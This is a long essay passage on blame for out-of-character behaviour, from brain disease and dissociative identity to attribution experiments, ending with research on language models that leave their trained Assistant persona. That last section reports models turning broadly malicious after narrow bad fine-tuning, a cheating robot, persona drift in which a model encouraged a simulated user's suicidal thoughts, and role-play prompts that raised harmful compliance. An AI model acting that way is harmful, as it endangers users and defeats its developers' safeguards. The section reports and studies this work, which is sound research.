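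Patients can also become responsible for managing an illness they did not choose. The schoolteacher had no reason to connect his first headache with his sexual behaviour, but when the headache returned a year after the operation, he had every reason to tell his doctors that he was collecting pornography again. If he was still able to tell them, he deserves some blame for hiding it, even if he could not resist the pornography. Similarly, a Parkinson's patient whose doctor has warned her about gambling can ask for a lower dose, or give her husband control of their savings, before she loses them. Asking may be a difficult decision, because a lower dose may make it harder for her to move.

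### When the new conduct becomes the character

The schoolteacher's conduct improved once his tumour was gone. Most patients with frontotemporal dementia cannot recover in this way, and many offend more than once. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* describes a study in which criminal acts recurred in 82 per cent of frontotemporal cases and 53 per cent of Alzheimer's cases.

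Suppose a disease causes a courteous man to begin insulting strangers, and he is still doing it three years later. The first insult astonished his wife, but now she expects them. Rudeness has become one of his traits, so the insults are in character and meet the character condition. Yet he is no more to blame than he was at the start, and probably less, because the disease has continued to destroy his capacity to understand and restrain himself. His excuse therefore never depended on his acting out of character, although the surprising change was a reason to take him to a doctor.

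Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024), in *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, describe a 45-year-old Swiss man with no criminal record who broke the law after developing the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia. The first assessment found him not responsible but could not estimate his risk of reoffending. A later one found the risk low because of how his illness had developed. Whether he was responsible and whether he would do it again are separate questions, and his family would have faced both. A wife may stop resenting her husband once she knows that he is ill, and still not trust him with her money.

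A permanent change in character doesn't always exempt a person from responsibility. A stroke might leave a woman irritable for life but otherwise able to think and plan as before. In the first weeks she has a good excuse for snapping at her children, since the anger is new and she does not yet know how to handle it. Five years later she knows that noise sets it off and that leaving the room helps, so her children can fairly complain if she stays and shouts. The stroke still causes her irritability, but she has had time to learn to manage it, as people born with a bad temper do.

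### One person with several identities

A person with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, has two or more distinct personality states, known as identities or alters, and memory gaps that ordinary forgetting does not explain. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual notes that some cultures describe the condition as possession. Many clinicians trace it to severe childhood abuse, while sceptics think that therapists' suggestions and popular stories produce much of what patients report.

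In an invented case, Anna, who has dissociative identity disorder, finds an unfamiliar coat in her wardrobe. She stole it the day before, while calling herself Beth, after waiting for the shop assistant to turn away. As Anna, she doesn't remember the theft. If Anna and Beth are two people, a court cannot punish Beth without also punishing Anna, who is innocent. The legal scholar Elyn Saks took this worry seriously and argued that courts should usually find people with the disorder not responsible.

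An Ohio appeal court had rejected a similar plea in *State v. Grimsley* (1982). A woman accused of drunk driving said that a second identity, Jennifer, had been in control at the time. The court answered that only one person was driving the car and that it did not matter which state of consciousness she was in.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Stephen Behnke defended a similar position in *Responsibility in Cases of Multiple Personality Disorder* (2000). They held that a patient's identities are states of a single person, and that courts should presume this person responsible unless she was insane by the ordinary test when she acted, for example because she had a delusion about what she was doing. As Beth, Anna knew that the coat belonged to the shop and took care not to be seen, so on this view she is responsible for stealing it even though she cannot remember it as Anna.

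Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews replied in *Identity, Control and Responsibility* (2002). They agree that there is only one person but think the disorder itself damages her control. People govern their conduct partly by drawing on their memories, plans and commitments, and someone in a dissociated state may be cut off from many of these. For example, Anna may have promised her sister never to steal again but be unable to remember the promise as Beth. An ordinary thief who forgets such a promise in the excitement could usually remember it if he stopped to think. Kennett and Matthews would therefore excuse people with the disorder much more often than Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would.

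Whether this argument applies seems to depend on the act. Beth did not need to remember a promise to know that she should not steal a coat, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke have the better case about the theft. But if she had sold a ring from Anna's drawer, unable to remember that it belonged to Anna's sister, she would have lacked the one fact that made the sale wrong.

It is also uncertain how completely one identity is cut off from another. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who reported no memory of what they had learned in a different identity, and found that the learning still affected their performance. So a patient's sincere report of amnesia does not prove that the memory was inaccessible. But remembering material from a laboratory task is very different from being able to recall a promise when tempted.

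Anna's memory loss affects what others can sensibly ask of her. She cannot tell the shopkeeper why she took the coat, and any remorse she expresses will be for something she knows about only from the evidence. But she can return the coat. Now that she knows what she does as Beth, she can also look for treatment and ask her sister to go shopping with her.

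## Experiments on how people explain surprising behaviour

Doctors had a brain scan to help explain why the schoolteacher's conduct had changed, but when a professor suddenly shouts at one of his assistants, the assistants have to explain it from what they know of him and of the day. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly by having participants read short stories or play simple games and changing one detail at a time.

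### Kelley's scheme

The social psychologist Harold Kelley wanted to know how ordinary people explain behaviour. *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, by Livengood and Rose, quotes one of his questions, which is whether someone who fails a test lacks ability or had a difficult test. Kelley proposed that people look for something that is present when the behaviour occurs and absent when it doesn't, and that they use three kinds of information to find it. The questions below apply this information to the professor.

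| Kelley's term | What the assistants would ask |
|---|---|
| **Consensus** | Do other people rebuke this assistant too? |
| **Distinctiveness** | Does he rebuke only her, or other people as well? |
| **Consistency** | Has he rebuked her on other occasions? |

On Kelley's scheme, behaviour that is unusual for a person points to circumstances. Suppose a supervisor rebukes his assistant. If he has rebuked everyone for years and nobody else rebukes her, the obvious explanation is something about him. If everybody who supervises her ends up rebuking her, and he is patient with all his other assistants, the explanation probably lies in her. But if he has met her every week and never rebuked her before, neither his temperament nor her work seems to explain it, because both were present in all the other weeks, so something about that day must have been different.

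This fits the rejected-paper version well. It is less helpful in the other two, because "circumstances" could mean a sleepless night, a drug, the first sign of a tumour or, for a healer in Dakhla, a jinni. The scheme can also mislead when a lasting trait is rarely provoked, as with the vindictive man whom hardly anyone has crossed. Kelley's method compares many occasions, but the assistants have only one outburst to explain, so they need some idea of how common each possible cause is and how often it leads to shouting.

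### What one outburst is evidence of

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, combines how common each possible cause is with how often it produces the behaviour. In an invented example, 10,000 professors all seem mild. Of these, 1,000 have a hidden bad temper that produces an outburst on one day in five. Another 8,900 have no such trait and lose their temper only under ordinary strain, on one day in a hundred. The remaining 100 have taken a drug or have an illness that produces an outburst on half of all days.

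On any one day, about 200 professors shout because of a bad temper, 89 because of strain, and 50 because of a drug or illness, which makes 339 in all. If the assistants know only that their professor is one of the 339, the chance that he has a bad temper is 200 divided by 339, or 59 per cent. If the same professors have another chance to shout the next day, about 40 of the 200 with a bad temper will do so again, along with 25 of the 50 affected by a drug or illness and, on average, fewer than one of the 89 who were under strain.

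| | Hidden trait | Ordinary strain | Drug or illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any outburst** | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| **Chance of an outburst on a given day** | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| **After one outburst** | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| **After a second, independent outburst** | 61% | 1% | 38% |

After one outburst, the hidden trait of a bad temper is the most likely explanation. Only one professor in ten has it, but it makes an outburst on a given day twenty times as likely as ordinary strain does. A second outburst almost rules out strain, but it hardly strengthens the case for a bad temper, because nearly all the probability that strain loses goes to a drug or illness. A third outburst would make a drug or illness the most likely explanation, at about 61 per cent. So colleagues who conclude after the third outburst that he must be bad-tempered could be revising their view in the wrong direction.

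These figures apply if the professor is a stranger. His assistants have watched him being patient for years, and a temper that shows one day in five can't stay hidden for that long. Suppose he has had just ten calm days, and that any drug or illness began only on the day of the outburst, so that he was previously as calm as most of his colleagues. The chance of a hidden trait then falls from 59 per cent to about 15, while the chance of strain rises to about 55 and that of a drug or illness to about 31. To this extent Kelley was right that a calm record makes a person's character a less likely explanation. But the record is poor evidence against a trait with a rare trigger. If only a rejected paper brings out the professor's temper, and this is his first rejection, his calm years are very weak evidence against it.

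The calculation also assumes that each cause is as likely to produce an outburst on the second day as on the first. Ordinary strain often lasts for days. If a professor who has shouted under strain has a one-in-five chance of doing so again the next day, strain accounts for about 21 per cent of second outbursts, rather than 1 per cent. Two outbursts in the same stressful week are therefore much weaker evidence of illness than two outbursts a year apart.

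Another assumption is that each outburst has only one of the three causes. In real life the causes can combine, as in *Kingston*, where the defendant claimed that a drug had released a desire he already had. The percentages also concern only what caused the outburst, not how much blame it deserves.

### Habits and causes

People seem to treat someone as less of a cause when the act was unusual for that person. The evidence comes from *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012), which argued against a view that several philosophers then shared. On that view, people tend to pick out as the cause of an event whatever departed from a norm, which could be either a rule about what people may do or a fact about what usually happens. If so, an unusual act should seem more like a cause than an ordinary one.

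Sytsma and colleagues pointed out that an act can be unusual for the person or unusual for the group. If nine in ten philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during the break in a seminar and the rest nearly always do, then when one of the smokers lights up, her behaviour is unusual for the department but usual for her. The researchers expected people to consider what is usual for the individual, not the group, since "everybody was doing it" may explain an act but rarely excuses it.

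The test used a story that other philosophers had devised. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One day an administrative assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, which causes a problem because the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Readers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the professor had caused the problem, and then how far they agreed that the administrative assistant had.

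Sytsma and colleagues ran six online studies with a total of 1,675 adult native English speakers who had little or no training in philosophy. Each study had between 151 and 760 participants. Participants were more willing to say that a man had caused the problem if he took pens almost every time he passed the desk than if he hardly ever did. Telling them that professors in general often or seldom take pens made no detectable difference. The effect of the individual's own habits could outweigh that of a rule about who was allowed to take pens. When Professor Smith broke the rule but seldom took pens, and the administrative assistant was allowed to take them and did so constantly, participants were less willing to say that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

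In the original story, the men took the pens in the morning and the problem arose later, so readers might have imagined that the habitual taker went back for several more. Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove the delay and got the same result. The largest study, which used sixteen versions of the rewritten story, also found that only the individual's own habits mattered.

Kelley's scheme predicts roughly this pattern, but Sytsma and colleagues explain it differently. They think that ordinary people who say someone "caused" a harm mostly mean that the person is responsible for it. A habitual jaywalker who causes an accident seems more to blame than an occasional one, because her habit made an accident likely sooner or later.

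This explanation works for pens and jaywalking, where each repetition adds to the risk. It applies less clearly to the mild professor, whose single rebuke hurt the assistant immediately. A notorious bully's rebuke would have hurt her at least as much, and readers would probably call the bully more responsible, but they might be thinking of all the other people he has hurt. The studies also measured only how much readers thought a man had caused the outcome. They did not measure whether readers thought he should apologise, or whether they thought acting out of character excused him.

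### Changes for the better

People also judge a departure from character by whether they approve of it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) examined what observers take to be a person's "true self", meaning what the person is really like deep inside. In their first study, observers were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In a second study, observers' own moral values influenced what they took to be another person's true self.

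If this is right, the assistants would explain opposite surprises in opposite ways. When a notoriously harsh professor is suddenly kind to a struggling student, his colleagues may feel that they have finally seen the real man, but when a mild professor is suddenly harsh, they may feel that it wasn't really him. Both acts are equally out of line with past behaviour, so a colleague who relied only on that behaviour would have to describe them in the same way.

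A replication supports the finding, though the effect looks smaller. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies online with about 800 people. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, explains that reviewers had approved the plan before the data existed, so the researchers could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. Participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way. They saw more of the true self in changes for the better, and in changes that agreed with their own political views, whether liberal or conservative.

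FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, part of a catalogue of replications, reports the size of the effect when participants had to choose between fixed answers. The effect size is the share of variation in answers associated with the kind of change, excluding variation from other known sources. It was 0.39 in the original study (uncertainty range 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). The ranges do not overlap, so the original study probably overestimated the effect, though the effect in the replication is still substantial for research of this kind.

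Participants also rated how far each change reflected a person's "surface self", as opposed to the true self. *Reply to decision letter #372* reports nearly identical average ratings for good and bad changes (47.4 and 47.6), and a higher average for neutral ones (54.3). So although participants were less willing to attribute bad changes than good ones to the true self, they were not more willing to attribute them to the surface self. Perhaps they attributed bad changes to something outside the person, but the ratings alone can't establish that.

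These experiments make it much more plausible that, as an earlier section suggested, readers call Huckleberry Finn's kindness the real Huck because they approve of it. Related research found that liberals were more likely to attribute a man's homosexual desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute his belief that such desires are wrong to his true self. People in Dakhla who blame a jinni for such desires may be judging in the same way. Participants may also be guided partly by what others approve of. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* reports that participants saw changes they thought socially normal as somewhat more reflective of the true self, but the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.07 and 0.30.

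People may nonetheless expect one another to behave badly. In the first of two experiments in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants read stories about people with several motives and predicted what they would do. They expected the characters to act on their worst motive, and to choose something worse than the participants themselves would have preferred. The two findings are compatible if people don't use the true self to predict behaviour. The assistants might believe that the professor is kind deep down and still avoid him when his papers are under review. In that case, their belief about his true self is a poor guide to his character, because his character, unlike his true self, has to show in what he notices, feels and does.

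### Impulsive kindness and impulsive anger

The professor's colleagues may also excuse him because he lost control for a moment. In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003) tested whether people apply that reasoning equally to good and bad acts. In one story, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, either calmly and deliberately or because he is overcome by uncontrollable anger. In another, he gives his only jacket to a homeless man on a freezing day, either deliberately or because of overwhelming and uncontrollable sympathy.

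In three experiments, with 189, 47 and 37 participants, Yale students rated good and bad acts done either on impulse or deliberately. They judged how moral the act was, how much praise or blame the person deserved, and how positively or negatively others should judge him. In all three experiments, they blamed people less for impulsive bad acts than for deliberate ones, but gave impulsive and deliberate good acts about the same praise. The experiments might have missed a small reduction in praise, especially the two with fewer participants, but acting on impulse reduced blame more than praise each time.

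Pizarro and colleagues explained this with Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. They suggested that observers assume Jack would be glad of his sympathy but would rather not have his anger, so the anger seems less his own. To test this, they told students in the second experiment that the person wished he did not have the impulse. The students then gave less praise for a good act too. Someone who gives money away in a burst of sympathy he wishes he did not feel seems less generous than someone who is happy to feel it.

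In the third experiment the students weren't told what the person wanted, and had to guess. On a nine-point scale, where nine meant that he really did want the impulse and five meant "neither", they gave an average of 6.8 for impulsive good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. So on the whole they assumed that the sympathetic man welcomed his sympathy, but not that the angry man either welcomed or rejected his anger. When the researchers controlled for these guesses, the asymmetry between praise and blame largely disappeared. However, this analysis cannot rule out that students first decided how much they liked someone and then guessed his wishes to match.

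The asymmetry need not be a mistake. On the whole-self view, overwhelming sympathy may deserve full praise because it shows how much Jack cares about other people, however little time he had to think. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) propose instead that people use blame mainly to punish and to signal their own good character, and praise mainly to build relationships. If so, it makes sense to ask how much control someone had before punishing him, but there is little to gain from asking before praising him.

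The stories state as a fact that Jack's anger was uncontrollable, but in real disputes that is usually what people disagree about. When the professor says that something made him do it, the assistants have only his word. The experiments indicate that the assistants would blame him less if they believed him, but can't show how easily people believe such a claim, or how often they should.

The stories also tell readers almost nothing about what Jack is normally like. An impulsive act can be in character, as it would be for a man who smashes a window every month. So the results apply directly to lapses of control, and to acting out of character only when people are surprised by a lapse of control. They apply to the mild professor whose paper was rejected, but they give no reason to expect that people would blame the honest bookkeeper less if she spends a month planning her one theft.

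### Bad outcomes and outside agents

Agamemnon blamed Zeus for a disastrous decision, and in all five situations that lead people in Dakhla to talk of jinn, the person or the neighbours think something has gone wrong. Experiments suggest that this is part of a wider tendency. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), the psychologist Carey Morewedge tested whether people see another agent behind bad events more readily than behind good ones.

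In some of his experiments people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The participants had to guess whether each offer came from a human or a computer. They guessed "human" more often when the offer was unusually mean than when it was unusually generous. The result was the same when the human partners had no money at stake, which suggests that participants weren't only reasoning that a human, unlike a computer, can gain from a mean offer.

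In Morewedge's other experiments, participants took gambles that they knew they were equally likely to win or lose. They were most likely to infer that another person had influenced the outcome when they lost, although that person was impartial. Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* adds that this held whether they had expected to win or to lose, so surprise alone does not explain the pattern. Morewedge compares it to baseball fans blaming a curse for their team's 86 years without a championship but crediting the players when the team won. In his view, people prefer to believe that somebody intended an outcome, and they like to keep the credit for good outcomes themselves.

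Infants may have a similar tendency. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed six-month-olds a mechanical claw that caused either a good or a bad outcome, and concluded that the infants treated the claw as an agent only when the outcome was bad. Further experiments suggested that this was because the outcome was bad, not because of how the claw moved. If so, the tendency does not depend on years of experience with people or on stories about spirits. But infants can't report what they think, so researchers have to infer beliefs about agency from their reactions, and that inference is uncertain.

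The professor who says that something made him do it has an extra motive for blaming an outside agent, because the bad act was his own. *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, published in June 2026, examined people who received feedback on their ability in a learning task and might suspect that somebody had manipulated it. They were more likely to attribute feedback to external causes when it was worse than they expected. When they did, they changed their opinion of themselves less.

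That may help explain why a sincere person would arrive at the professor's story. It could also harm him, since a man who attributes his outburst to something else will learn less about what sets it off. But in the same study, participants overall changed their opinion of their ability more after bad surprises than after good ones, particularly if they had low self-esteem or more symptoms of depression. So some people in the professor's position would probably blame themselves too much.

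Gambling in a laboratory is very different from suspecting a jinni. Morewedge's participants already knew that another person might be involved and had only to decide whether he was responsible this time. In that respect they were more like people in Dakhla, who already believe in jinn, than like a London colleague who does not. The experiments may help explain when believers suspect a spirit, but not why anyone believes in spirits. People in Mayotte also credit spirits with doing good, as in Lambek's account of a spirit that reassured a worried household.

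### Gadgets with minds of their own

When a colleague's behaviour stops making sense, people are often tempted to stop looking for reasons and suspect a fault. They seem tempted to do the opposite with machines. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley remarks that drivers give no thought to a car that starts, but treat one that won't start as if it had a mind and get angry with it.

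In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge, Epley and colleagues reported six studies of anthropomorphism, which they defined as attributing humanlike characteristics, especially a mind, to something that is not human. They proposed that people do this partly because they want to understand, predict and control what is around them. A mind is a familiar kind of explanation, so people fall back on it when they have no better one.

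In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people rated a dog that others considered unpredictable as having more humanlike traits, such as a conscious will, than a predictable dog. People who generally had a strong desire for control rated both dogs as more humanlike than other people did. But the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. Waytz and colleagues therefore varied predictability themselves by describing the same kinds of gadget as either predictable or unpredictable. The gadgets described as unpredictable seemed more humanlike to people, as did a machine whose behaviour they had an incentive to predict correctly.

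Brain scans showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds, which is some evidence that the participants were not merely using a figure of speech. In the last study, treating something as humanlike made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. Dennett's intentional stance has to yield successful predictions, whereas Waytz and colleagues measured whether people felt they understood. Someone who decides that his printer hates him may feel less baffled but still be unable to predict when it will jam.

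Surprise thus seems to have opposite effects on how people think about colleagues and machines. Observers may give up whatever kind of explanation they normally use. They assume that a colleague acts for reasons and a printer doesn't, so a colleague's senseless rebuke makes them think of brain chemistry and an erratic printer makes them think of spite. The spirit stance would then be a third kind of explanation they could turn to. No experiment described here compares the three directly.

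### A robot that cheats

People attribute minds to some machines that misbehave, but not all. In *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), Elaine Short and colleagues had 60 people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played fairly throughout with one group. With a second group, it occasionally announced that it had won a round it had just lost. With a third, it occasionally changed its hand gesture after seeing the person's, so that it won.

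Both kinds of cheating gave the robot the same benefit, and players were more engaged with a cheating robot than with a fair one. They tended to treat the false announcement as a malfunction, as if the robot had misread a hand or mixed up its words, but when the robot changed its gesture, they tended to say that it was cheating and to describe it as though it intended to win.

The difference makes sense because a simple fault could produce a wrong announcement, but it is much harder to see how one could make the robot notice that it is losing and switch to exactly the gesture that beats the other player's. The professor's rebuke is like the changed gesture. A man who calls an assistant by the wrong name may just be tired, but a harsh remark aimed at her particular weaknesses looks intended, even when nobody can find a reason for it.

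Changing the gesture also involved more movement, which might make a robot seem more alive. Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues (2015) tested this with 83 people in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*. Their robot always changed its gesture, sometimes to win, sometimes to lose and sometimes to draw. Players were more likely to report the change, protest aloud and call the robot unfair when it turned a loss into a win, so movement alone did not cause these reactions. As with Morewedge's gambles, people noticed an agent most readily when the surprise was bad for them.

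Culture affects which human qualities people see in a robot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people watched humans interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (roughly, that objects or places can have a spirit) were more inclined to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion, while Western participants with such beliefs were more inclined to attribute emotion, but not thought. So players from other cultures might not respond to a cheating robot as Short's did.

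### Explanations that can be checked

Most of these experiments show how people judge but not whether they judge correctly, because there is nothing to check their answers against. When liberals and conservatives disagree about which of a man's conflicting attitudes belongs to his true self, they can't both be right, but nothing measured in the experiment shows which group is. A survey also can't settle whether impulsive kindness deserves full praise, because even if most people think it does, they may not have good grounds for thinking so.

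In Morewedge's gambles, by contrast, participants who took a loss as better evidence of interference than a win were mistaken, because the odds were even and the other person was impartial. Short and her colleagues had deliberately programmed their robot to cheat in both ways, so a player who attributed the false announcement to a malfunction was also mistaken. A player who said that the robot intended to win was responding to a real difference in its behaviour, but whether the robot had an intention of its own depends on what one thinks an intention is.

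Freire and colleagues make a similar point about conversational programs, whose fluent language leads people to see a mind behind it whether or not they have good grounds to. They also describe a well-known evolutionary explanation for why people see agents so readily. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does little harm, but failing to recognise a real predator can be fatal, so a tendency to see too many agents could have been useful even though it was often wrong.

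If this explanation is correct, people have little reason to trust the tendency when deciding whom to blame, because a false alarm then causes more than a moment's fright. Fayza's cousin was accused of sorcery because people looked for somebody behind Fayza's troubles. The opposite mistake also does harm, since the assistant gets no apology if the professor's colleagues wrongly attribute his rebuke to illness.

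Experimenters could learn more about how accurately people explain behaviour by using cases where the cause is known. They might show observers recordings of outbursts by patients before and after successful treatment, mixed with outbursts by healthy people under strain, and count how often the observers told them apart. The observers would still need more than a few minutes to get to know the people they were judging. The professor's assistants have known him for years, will have to work with him next term, and can ask him what happened, whereas a reader who gives Jack a score out of nine will never meet him, and the reader's mistakes have no consequences.

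## Language models that depart from their trained character

Observers seldom know for certain why a person has done something surprising. Researchers who study language models sometimes do know why a model has, because they caused the change themselves by altering its training, instructions or internal activity. They can then test whether conduct that doesn't fit the model's usual character comes from its own disposition, from a malfunction, or from another persona that training or a user has brought on. This other persona corresponds to the jinni in the spirit stance, since its character explains what the usual one cannot.

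### How a model acquires a persona

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. The writing contains many kinds of speaker, so the resulting "base model" can continue a text in the voice of a pirate, a nurse or a swindler. The developer then trains it to play mainly one part, a helpful, honest and harmless "Assistant". *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods for this second stage. The model may imitate selected conversations, receive rewards for the kinds of reply that people rate highly, or be trained to follow a written statement of how it should behave.

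A model departs from this persona when it does something that the persona gave people no reason to expect. People may base their expectations on what the developer intended or on what the model usually does, and the two can differ. A model that flatters everyone is in character by the second standard, even if its developer dislikes the flattery. A user who asks a model to play a pirate also has no reason to be surprised when it does. The hard cases are those in which the model's behavior changes without anyone asking for it.

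### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The flawed code did not have this effect when the users in the examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security.

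In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results with bad advice. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then tested them with 44 prompts on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user asked for quick ways to get money, a copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, among other things. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

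An ordinary malfunction does not explain this well. Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new ones before scoring, so the misaligned answers they counted were coherent. Robbing a bank is a bad suggestion, but it answers the question. Like the cheating robot's change of gesture, it fits the situation too well to look like a simple fault. From Dennett's design stance, something had gone wrong, since no developer wants a model that recommends robbery. But the model was doing what its latest training had made likely, so the fault lay in the training examples and in how far their effect spread.

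A second experiment supports the explanation that the model takes on another persona. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by giving it a higher score for wrong answers than for right ones. It became misaligned too, although a score contains far less information than thousands of written examples. They suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

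### A persona that researchers can measure

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that change with the text it is processing. Wang and colleagues used a second program to break this activity in GPT-4o into 2.1 million simpler components, called features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most during the bad training and strengthened each in turn to see its effect. Ten had an especially strong influence on misalignment.

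The strongest feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on passages where morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the badly trained copies. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, which may be why copies trained on blatantly wrong advice often gave absurd or satirical answers.

This bears on the objection to the character condition that a trait explains nothing if the act is the only sign of it. The toxic persona feature has other signs. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The researchers could therefore detect a disposition before it affected the model's answers to their test, whereas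 the professor's assistants have no such measure of his temper.

It is harder to say whether the toxic persona is the model's own disposition or somebody else's. A jinni and the person it possesses have separate histories, but the toxic persona and the Assistant come from the same training and run on the same network. The Assistant is more plausibly the model's own character only because it is the one that normally appears. But after the bad training, a copy that often recommends crimes is acting in character for that copy, much as insults become characteristic of a man whose dementia has made him rude for years. Its behavior is out of character only compared with the model the researchers started with.

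They could also undo the change quickly. After 35 training steps on correct code, a copy that had been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training on correct health advice brought the figure down to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health. Some other kinds of bad conduct did not return fully to their original levels. Still, no human trait disappears this fast, so a model's dispositions are "lasting" only until somebody retrains it.

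Later work suggests that a model's state before bad training affects how it behaves afterward. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow training was broad but uneven, with the model giving much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training. This resembles the medical cases in which an illness may have released an old inclination, except that here researchers had a record of the earlier state.

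### Drifting away from the Assistant

Models can also leave their usual persona during a conversation, without any change in training. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, studied this in three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and recorded its internal activity. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Evaluators and reviewers were at one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters were at or near the other. The researchers called this dimension the Assistant Axis.

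The researchers changed a model's conduct by pushing it along the axis. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo when they pushed it away from the Assistant end.

The axis partly existed before the second stage of training. Pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to be a blend of helpful human characters that the model had already learned from books and websites.

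To study drift, the researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional troubles as if in therapy or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended by encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So a drifting model is more like a person with Doris's local traits, who behaves differently as the situation changes, than like a man slowly losing his temper. The comparison is imperfect, because what a user writes also depends on how the conversation has gone so far.

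A model's distance from the Assistant only moderately predicts bad conduct. The researchers gave a model a role, asked it an ordinary question, and then asked it something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further its first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, but the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires knowing which character it has taken on, much as the families of possessed people ask what a spirit is like.

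Some users change the persona on purpose. The three models complied with harmful requests between 65 and 89 per cent of the time when told to play a character likely to help, but less than 5 per cent of the time when the same requests came without a character. The researchers then tested a limit on how far a model's activity could move from the Assistant end. In Qwen and Llama, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

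This is better evidence about causes than most medical cases can provide, because the researchers could move a model in either direction whenever they liked, while the schoolteacher's doctors had only a single sequence of changes to study. But the users were simulated, and all three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may stay in their persona more consistently or depart from it in other ways.

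### Disowning a word

When the professor says that something made him do it, he is reporting on his own mind, and his colleagues can't check the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic could check a similar report from a Claude model. He wrote the single word "bread" into the model's reply to a sentence about a crooked painting. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that the word was a mistake.

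In other trials, Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's internal activity from before the reply. The model then tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes gave a reason for having said it. The word suited the sentence no better than before, so the model was judging at least partly by whether its earlier activity contained something that matched the word.

The first denial was correct and the later acceptance was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word. If people judge their own acts in a similar way, a sincere "I meant to" could be as mistaken as a sincere "something made me", and the no-reason professor's admission that he meant the rebuke would be less conclusive than it seems. That is a large assumption, since nobody has shown that people and models do this alike. Lindsey also stressed that the models' ability was unreliable. In a related test, the best of them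 noticed a planted concept only about a fifth of the time.

### Is anyone behind the role?

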